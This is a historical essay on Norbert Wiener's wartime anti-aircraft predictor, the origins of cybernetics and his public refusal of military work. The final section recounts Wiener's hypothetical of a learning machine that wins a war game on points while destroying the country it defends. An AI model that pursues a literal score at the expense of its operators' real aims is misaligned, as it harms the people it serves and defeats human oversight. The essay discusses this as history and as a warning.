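Wiener and Bigelow deliberately made the control awkward. Turning it changed the second spot's speed rather than its position, and weights and springs gave the operator a false sense of the movement. Nobody could follow the first spot accurately, but each person's errors had a fairly steady statistical pattern. The apparatus turned the distance between the spots into a voltage. One pen recorder plotted this voltage directly, and another plotted it after it passed through the prediction circuit. They set the circuit from the autocorrelation of earlier runs, adjusting it to each operator and even to that operator's stage of training.

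On 1 July 1942 they demonstrated it to Weaver, Poitras, Thornton Fry and Stibitz. Stibitz took the controls and recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". Weaver wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". Its usefulness was doubtful because, as Wiener remembered it, the machine predicted about half a second ahead, while a heavy gun needed 20 seconds or more. The circuit also used data from earlier runs by the same person, whereas a battery would have only a few seconds to observe an unfamiliar pilot.

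Section D-2 asked for better information about real flights before deciding what to do. In late summer Wiener and Bigelow toured military bases and laboratories. According to Weaver, they had no itinerary or authorizations. Within a day his office was receiving telegrams asking where "these two infants" were. Wiener and Bigelow brought back records of two flights, numbered 303 and 304, from the army's Antiaircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina.

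### Tests on recorded flights

Wiener compared his method with a much simpler one from Bode's work at the Bell Telephone Laboratories. Bode's predictor extended a straight line from a remembered past position, the "memory point", through the present position. With a memory point ten seconds back and a 20-second prediction, it added twice the aircraft's movement over the past ten seconds to its present position. Wiener's calculation also added the ten most recent one-second movements to the present position, but Bode's method gave each movement a weight of 2, while Wiener chose the weights that minimized the mean square error on flight 303. Before choosing them, he used the frequency spectrum to separate slow changes, which he took to be the aircraft's motion, from faster ones, which he took to be tracking errors.

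No guns were fired in these tests. Wiener counted a hit whenever the predicted position came within 40 yards of the actual one. He submitted results on 1 December 1942 and again on 15 January 1943:

| Report and method | Hits on 303 | Hits on 304 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December: Wiener's method | 43 | 48 | 91 |
| December: ten-second memory point | 41 | 53 | 94 |
| January: Bode's method, fixed memory point | 6 | 35 | 41 |
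| January: ten-second memory point | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| January: Bode's method with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 | 72 |

In December, Wiener's method was closer to the true position than the memory-point method 67 percent of the time on flight 303, the flight that had supplied its weights, but scored only two more hits. On flight 304, a fairer test, the memory-point method was closer 57 percent of the time and scored five more hits.

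For the January report, Wiener applied his theory to the sideways errors of Bode's method, using statistics from both flights and no longer limiting himself to ten seconds of past data. The resulting method did much better than Bode's with a fixed memory point, but slightly worse than Bode's with a memory point that followed ten seconds behind the aircraft. Wiener could find corrections that helped on either flight alone, but none that helped on both. The counts for the ten-second method on flight 303 also differ greatly between the December and January reports (41 and 22). He did not explain why, so it is safer to compare methods within each report than across the two.

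The choice of mean square error explains part of the disappointment. If one predictor misses by 30, 30 and 300 yards and another by 60, 60 and 200, the second has about half the mean square error of the first, but it scores no hits and the first scores two. Wiener's method did reduce the mean square error on both flights, mostly by reducing large errors at the start of flight 303. He understood the problem, and wrote that a shell that burst 100 yards away was as useless as one that burst a mile away. Division 7 added a note that this was too strong, because some damaging shells burst more than 400 feet from their targets.

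The data had faults too. The trackers had measured only angles and assumed a constant altitude, so any climb or descent looked like sideways or forward motion. Wiener also had data from only two flights, made under similar conditions with similar aircraft. He thought a reliable design would need dozens of recorded flights, and probably hundreds.

### The end of the project

In June 1942 Wiener still believed in the project and told Weaver that it deserved a considerable expansion. Bigelow lost confidence first. In November he told Weaver that the method had no practical application to fire control at that time, and he doubted that Wiener would bring himself to admit it. Three weeks later, in his December report, Wiener concluded that his method offered no practical improvement over the memory-point method or existing directors, and he advised the NDRC to concentrate on equipment that was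 quick to produce and simple to use.

Wiener thought the main reason was that an aircraft had a considerable chance of changing course during the shell's 20-second flight. He considered evasive turns at high altitude too sharp to predict, and army officers told him that long, steady turns were rare in combat. That left small departures from a straight course. Predicting these better would have saved ammunition, but simple smoothing already did well. He expected his method to do better over shorter times, but the army attacked close targets with light automatic guns, whose crews could correct their aim by watching the glowing tracer shells. An elaborate predictor would have made these guns less portable.

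The theory also assumed conditions that gunners seldom had. *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction* (Zadeh and Ragazzini, 1950) described two of them: the series had to be stationary, meaning that its statistical character stayed the same over time, and the designer had to know the correlations in advance. But a bomber could fly steadily one minute and dodge the next. Wiener went too far when he took his results as a sign that existing directors were close to the best that "any imaginable apparatus" could achieve. He had tested linear methods on two imperfectly recorded flights, and his main calculation minimized a quantity that he knew was a poor measure of hits.

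Division 7 ended the project in early 1943, and Bigelow moved to a statistical fire-control group at Columbia University. Hathcock and colleagues attribute the decision to the device's complexity, which certainly counted against it, but Wiener's figures were a stronger reason, since even a simple version would have been hard to justify if it scored no more hits. Division 7 still judged the study worthwhile for the general theory and because it was important to know how well the statistical method worked.

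### The M-9 director

The army got better directors during the war, though some of the improvements were modest. The United Shoe Machinery Corporation designed an attachment that smoothed the Sperry director's estimates of velocity over about three seconds, and Division 7 had a similar device put into production. Wiener thought that even a statistically corrected version of Bode's predictor would do little better than such equipment.

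The larger change was the M-9, the first electrical director, which the Bell Telephone Laboratories had begun developing before Wiener received his contract. It was an analog computer that used voltages and feedback amplifiers, whereas the Sperry directors used shafts and gears. The army paired it with the SCR-584, a radar from the Radiation Laboratory that followed an aircraft automatically and measured its distance. The optical range finder had been a director's least reliable source of data. The radar, the M-9 and powered guns could together aim at targets that the crew could not see.

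The army put the M-9 and the SCR-584 into service together in 1944. That summer, batteries used them with great success against German V-1 flying bombs, which suited straight-line prediction well because they had no pilot to take evasive action and usually held a steady course. Engineers had designed both devices well before Wiener finished his theory, so their success owed little to his predictor.

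### The contracts and Bush's part

Section D-2 and Division 7 awarded 80 contracts, 51 to companies and 29 to universities, for a little over $10 million. Wiener's two contracts cost just over $30,000, about 0.3 percent of the total. The largest contract, for the Bell Telephone Laboratories' work on directors, cost $1,273,000. Most of the others dealt with practical parts of the anti-aircraft system, such as range finders, servomechanisms and testing equipment. Researchers on one project found that uneven air temperatures inside range finders caused errors, which they reduced by filling the instruments with helium.

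Division 7 was also less willing than Section D-2 to fund research without a quick military use. Universities received 44 percent of the fire-control contracts awarded before 1943, but only 18 percent of those Division 7 awarded. Wiener's project came up for review just as this policy was taking hold. Weaver nevertheless told the division in 1944 that the theory and practice of smoothing data would be among the outstanding contributions of its fire-control work.

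Bush was directly involved in fire control mainly at the beginning. He explained the history of directors to Weaver in July 1940, and in September the two men visited the army's proving ground at Aberdeen, Maryland, to see the M-4. As the organization grew, he left the technical work to the sections. From June 1941 he headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a larger agency that included the NDRC. Caldwell proposed Wiener's project and Weaver supervised it. Division 7, under Harold Hazen, who had worked with Bush on calculating machines at MIT, decided to end it.

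## Later accounts and public statements: cybernetics and Wiener's refusal of military work

Wiener's predictor was never used to aim a gun, but he came to regard it as one of the starting points of a new science. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he finished in Mexico City in November 1947, he explained that the fire-control problem had forced him to think about people, because a gunner followed the aircraft through a sight and a pilot steered it. Radar could eventually replace the gunner, but the calculation would still have to account for the enemy pilot. Wiener and Bigelow therefore had to describe people and machinery in the same terms. They understood machinery far better than psychology, so they looked for a mechanical equivalent of the gunner and the pilot.

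### Feedback and purpose tremor

They found one in negative feedback. Both men seemed to watch their errors and act to reduce them, as a servomechanism does. Wiener's everyday example was picking up a pencil. A person decides to pick it up but doesn't consciously contract one muscle after another. Sight and the sense of limb position continually show how far the hand still has to go.

Engineers like strong feedback because it makes a machine less dependent on its load. Suppose that a gun turret turns through *A*/(1 + *A*) of the angle its operator asks for, where *A* is the strength of the amplification. If cold grease halves *A* from 10 to 5, the response falls only from 0.91 to 0.83. If *A* falls from 100 to 50, the response hardly changes, from 0.99 to 0.98. But a correction that is too strong can overshoot. As an illustration, imagine a hand that starts 10 centimeters short of a glass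 and moves in steps, each a fixed multiple of the error it has just sensed:

| Size of correction | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × error | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 × error | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2.5 × error | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |

A negative number means the hand has gone past the glass. With the largest correction, the hand swings wider at every step and never settles on the glass. Delay makes this worse because the hand is then responding to an error that has already changed.

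Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that if people control their movements by feedback, some illness should produce the same wild swings. They asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School whom Wiener knew from monthly dinners on scientific method, whether there was one. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was, and that it was called purpose tremor. The patient is steady at rest but shakes more and more when reaching for something. The condition often follows an injury to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Physicians also knew the effects of too little feedback. Patients with tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that damages the spinal nerves, lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot pick up a pencil without watching their hand.

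Wiener called Rosenblueth's answer "a most significant confirmation", but a tremor can resemble an unstable servomechanism and still have a different cause. In 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth tested the idea more severely by loading a thigh muscle in cats until a tap set off clonus, a rhythmic series of contractions. They measured how single impulses passed through the circuit of nerve and muscle, then used the servo engineers' methods to calculate a rate of 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but were mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement excellent, although both men wanted to repeat the work before publishing it. The circuit behaved roughly like the engineers' linear systems only when he and Rosenblueth used the logarithm of the number of nerve impulses per second.

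### "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology"

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published their ideas in the journal *Philosophy of Science* in 1943, as the predictor project was ending. They proposed to classify behavior from the outside, by how an object's output relates to its input. Active behavior, in which the object itself supplies the energy, could be purposeful or random. Some purposeful behavior uses no feedback while it is under way, as when a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim. A torpedo that seeks its target does correct its course. A cat chasing a mouse also predicts, running toward where the mouse will be, just as an anti-aircraft battery has to aim at where the plane will be.

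The three men used "teleological", the old philosophical word for behavior explained by its goal, to mean purpose controlled by feedback. This removed the traditional difficulty of a future goal causing a present movement, because the present error now caused the movement. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, points out that negative feedback was already familiar from steam-engine governors and thermostats. He considers the paper new in how widely it generalized the idea, to machines, animals and deliberate human action, and he credits Rosenblueth's thinking for this.

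The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the paper's definition of purpose excluded nothing. The historian Peter Galison recounts the dispute in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). Under the definition, a clock that broke down at midnight on New Year's Eve might have had that moment as its goal, and a brick that fell on a passerby might have had a goal too. Wiener and Rosenblueth replied that they were content to call a weighted roulette wheel purposeful, though only passively so. That concession did little to support the broad definition. The narrower idea of control by feedback holds up better against Taylor's examples, because a falling brick, unlike a torpedo, does not turn back toward its target when pushed off course.

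### What the 1948 book added

*Cybernetics* covered communication as well as control. Feedback requires a signal that reports the error, so Wiener and Bigelow concluded that control engineering and communication engineering were inseparable and that both dealt with messages. Wiener defined a message as a series of measurable events spread out in time. An aircraft's track, a telephone current and a train of nerve impulses all fit this definition, so he could apply the predictor's statistical methods to all three.

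Wiener also needed a measure of information. His unit was one decision between two equally likely alternatives, so picking one of eight equally likely messages takes three units. Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories reached the same idea at about the same time while studying codes, whereas Wiener came to it through noise in electrical filters.

The book also drew on Wiener's interest in computers. A nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a binary digit is either 1 or 0. The physiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts had used symbolic logic to describe networks of such cells, and Wiener showed Pitts that equivalent networks could be built from vacuum tubes. In the winter of 1943–1944 Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann brought computer designers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton. From 1946 the Josiah Macy Foundation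 held regular meetings that also included psychologists and anthropologists.

Wiener's group named the field "cybernetics", from the Greek word for steersman, in the summer of 1947. That year a Paris publisher asked Wiener for a short book on his ideas. He later admitted that he wrote it partly to get out of debt, and said that its large sales astonished everyone involved.

### Galison's and Mindell's readings

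Wiener presents the predictor as the decisive step toward cybernetics, and Galison agrees but draws a darker conclusion. Gunners could not question the enemy pilot and saw only the aircraft's movements, so Wiener treated pilot and aircraft as a single "black box", a device known only by what goes in and what comes out. He then described the Allied gunner in the same way, and later human beings in general. Galison thinks cybernetics kept a wartime picture of a cold, calculating enemy and applied it to everyone. He does not claim that the field could only have arisen this way, and he notes that later users such as the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had no interest in killing anyone.

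Galison's argument rests largely on how Wiener described the pilot and the order in which he extended that description to others. Wiener's own accounts support the step from pilot to gunner but fit Galison's picture of a calculating enemy less well. Wiener wrote in 1948 that if a pilot used his freedom as a good poker player would, gunners could hardly hit him except with wasteful barrage fire. Prediction was worth trying because violent turns could make the pilot black out or break up the aircraft, the controls took time to act, and a man under fire would probably do what his training had taught him. Wiener was therefore counting on the pilot to calculate rather little, and none of his data came from enemy pilots.

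Mindell argues, from technical papers, company records and the NDRC's files, that engineers at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, Sperry and MIT had joined control to communication before Wiener named the combination. Bell engineers developed negative-feedback amplifiers for long-distance telephone lines in the late 1920s, worked out when such amplifiers would oscillate and later used them in the M-9 director. Sperry designed its directors to include soldiers, who matched dials to reduce a visible error. Harold Hazen published a theory of servomechanisms in 1934, and in May 1941 he urged Weaver to have the NDRC study the human operator as a link in the control system.

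Mindell has the better evidence on the origin of the ideas. Wiener acknowledged some predecessors, including James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors and a textbook on servomechanisms by LeRoy MacColl of the Bell Telephone Laboratories, but his introduction does not mention Hazen. The two readings are compatible in one respect, because Najafi and Galison also discuss the thousands of engineers who came out of the war with experience of feedback and were ready to understand Wiener. Most of those engineers had not looked for diseases of feedback in a hospital, or built a statistical theory of messages and offered it to physiologists.

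### "A Scientist Rebels"

By the time he wrote the book, Wiener had publicly refused to help with weapons. A research scientist working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the NDRC, almost certainly the "yellow peril", which was out of print. Wiener (1947) published his refusal as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, in the January issue of the *Atlantic Monthly*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* dates the refusal to 1946. It attributes the request to the Air Force, but the *Atlantic*'s editor wrote at the time that the request came from a company scientist.

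Wiener conceded that he could not keep the paper from anyone determined to get it. The paper belonged to the government, and he told the man to request it there. He withheld only his own help, and he called this a protest "pro forma".

He then explained why he would not follow the scholarly custom of giving information to anyone who seriously asked for it. The custom assumed that supplying knowledge was harmless, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that it might not be. In his view, the atomic scientists had given unlimited power to the people they trusted least. Wiener thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He believed guided missiles could be used only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give Americans no protection. Anyone unwilling to take part in such killing had to consider who received their ideas.

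Wiener warned that continuing military restrictions on discussion among scientists in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He admitted that he was now censoring himself, but wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." He ended by saying he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he circulated the letter so that other scientists could decide for themselves.

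The refusal was a change for Wiener, who had volunteered for war work in 1940 and recalled that its morality had not concerned him directly until late in the war. When the chemist Harold Urey sought his help with separating uranium, Wiener showed little enthusiasm, but his reasons were practical. He had no special qualification for the problem and was busy with the predictor. He was glad that the bomb spared the Americans an invasion of Japan. But a great war had always needed the prolonged effort of millions of people, and it frightened him that a few thousand could now threaten to destroy millions at little immediate risk to themselves.

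These explanations date from 1956, and their chronology is unreliable. Wiener placed the start of the affair in the autumn of 1944 and described the letter before he described the bombing of Hiroshima, although he mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki in it. The letter is better evidence of why he refused.

### The Harvard symposium

Wiener soon had to apply his new rule. He had agreed to speak at a conference on computing machines that Howard Aiken was organizing at Harvard for January 1947. By his own account, he then received an invitation to join a computing project in California whose machines the military would monopolize for years. He declined, and felt that he could not refuse one military connection while accepting another. About two weeks before the conference, he asked Aiken to release him. Aiken crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programs. When reporters asked whether this had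 to do with the *Atlantic* letter, Wiener said it did. Wiener wrote that Aiken suspected a plot to embarrass him.

*A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*, the meeting's report, confirms the military connection. Harvard and the navy's Bureau of Ordnance sponsored the meeting jointly, and 336 people attended between 7 and 10 January. The program does not list Wiener. Richard Courant spoke on solving partial differential equations numerically, which was the task of the machine Wiener had proposed in 1940, and other speakers discussed magnetic storage. Wiener's former colleagues did not join his protest. Stibitz and Caldwell gave papers, and Bigelow registered.

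Wiener was not perfectly consistent. At an earlier meeting in Princeton, he had lectured on prediction theory, knowing that the military could eventually use it. He had counted on the talk's abstractness and his colleagues' inertia to delay that use. In practice, his rule applied more to sponsors and direct requests than to the mathematics.

### Replies to Wiener

Some of the sharpest criticism of Wiener's refusal came from the left. In *Pure Science*, a two-part article in the socialist weekly *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) praised Wiener's courage at a time when, he thought, the military controlled nearly all serious research. But in the second part he called the refusal "a brave but utopian gesture". He argued that nobody can tell which discoveries will become militarily useful, so a scientist who withholds some results on this ground would seem obliged to withhold them all. He also asked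 how anyone could condemn missiles and accept the bombing of whole districts by aircraft, and he thought it unfair to blame the generals for the atomic bomb, since scientists, including Einstein, had pressed the government to build it.

The first objection is weaker than it looks. A scientist can learn far more about the likely use of a paper from a missile builder's request than from the paper's mathematics, and can refuse the request without suppressing the paper. The second objection is harder to answer, because Wiener does not mention the ordinary bombing of cities in his letter.

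His claim that guided missiles could only kill civilians was also wrong. The Bell Telephone Laboratories had been working since 1945 on Nike, a guided missile for shooting down bombers. According to Open Library, the physicist Louis Ridenour, who answered Wiener in the *Atlantic* in 1947, had led the team that developed the SCR-584, the radar that helped protect British civilians from the V-1. Wiener's paper was about the same kind of defense. Ridenour and Einstein (1947) discussed the broader issue in *Military support of American science, a danger?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

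Bush had made the case for organized military research before Wiener wrote his letter. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his July 1945 report to the president, he argued that modern war depended on the most advanced science and that civilian scientists had to continue some military work in peacetime. He wanted a civilian-controlled body to direct this work, funded directly by Congress and able to start its own projects, much as the NDRC had done. Bush shared much of Wiener's view of secrecy and urged the government to release most wartime research. But he thought civilian scientists inside the system could keep military research sensible, while Wiener thought scientists who joined it lost control of what they made.

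Events soon bore out part of Wiener's worry. In October 1946 the physicist Philip Morrison, quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, said that the armed services had wholly or partly funded half the papers at a recent physics meeting. Some schools got 90 percent of their research money from the navy. Morrison feared that the generous contracts would later come with demands for weapons. The money came from the services themselves, so this was not quite Bush's plan either.

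### The reprinted report

Within a year of his letter, Wiener had changed his mind about what withholding his work could achieve. In the 1948 introduction he wrote that the new techniques belonged to the age, and that suppressing them would only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought the best he and his colleagues could do was explain the dangers to the public and work in fields far from war, such as physiology. He wrote that they were handing their science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima", and he had only "a very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the harm.

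The same introduction mentions that the out-of-print government document was to be reprinted. It came out in 1949 with the government's permission, so the missile engineer could now buy the work Wiener had refused to send him. Wiener acknowledged in 1956 that researchers were still using it for military as well as general purposes, and he believed that a copy had reached Russia. Publishing it was in some tension with the last promise in his letter. Strictly, he had promised only to withhold future work, and the report was seven years old. But he did more than allow the old report to circulate, because he published a better edition, with an appendix by Norman Levinson that made the methods clearer.

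The cultural scholar Xuenan Cao (2025) argues in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* that the 1964 reprint let the American state turn attention from the atomic bomb to civilian technology, and that Wiener, under moral pressure, steered attention the same way. Cao cites as evidence the reprint's preface, which presents the work as a contribution to communication systems and does not mention missiles.

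Wiener certainly wanted to move his own research away from war, and said so. The rest of Cao's argument is less convincing. Cao quotes passages that treat prediction as a problem of communication, but Wiener wrote them in 1942, three years before Hiroshima. He described the anti-aircraft work openly in *Cybernetics*, which sold far better than the report. Cao also admits that the report was much too technical for the general public, so it was an unlikely way to improve the state's reputation.

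### Machines that pursue a literal goal

Wiener later warned about weapons that might make decisions. He always thought of such machines as serving someone else's purposes. Nemenyi notes in *Robot Makes Free* that Wiener called them "automatic" and avoided "autonomous". In a 1950 talk before a performance of the play *R.U.R.*, Wiener imagined an aircraft factory where one human expert told two dozen robots what to do.

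Learning machines made giving such instructions more dangerous. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener reported that a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. In a new chapter he considered a machine that learned in a similar way when to launch a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of nuclear war to teach it, so it would have to learn from war games, and it would pursue whatever counted as winning in those games. He feared it might win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend.

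Suppose, for example, that the machine gains a point for each enemy base destroyed and loses one for each of its own. An attack that destroys fifty bases and loses forty scores ten, while peace scores zero, so the machine attacks. The score does not include the cities around the bases. Wiener compared such a machine to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes for £200, and the talisman grants the wish by killing his son, whose employer pays that sum in compensation. Wiener's own predictor had a milder form of the same fault. It reduced the mean square error, as designed, but did not increase the number of hits.
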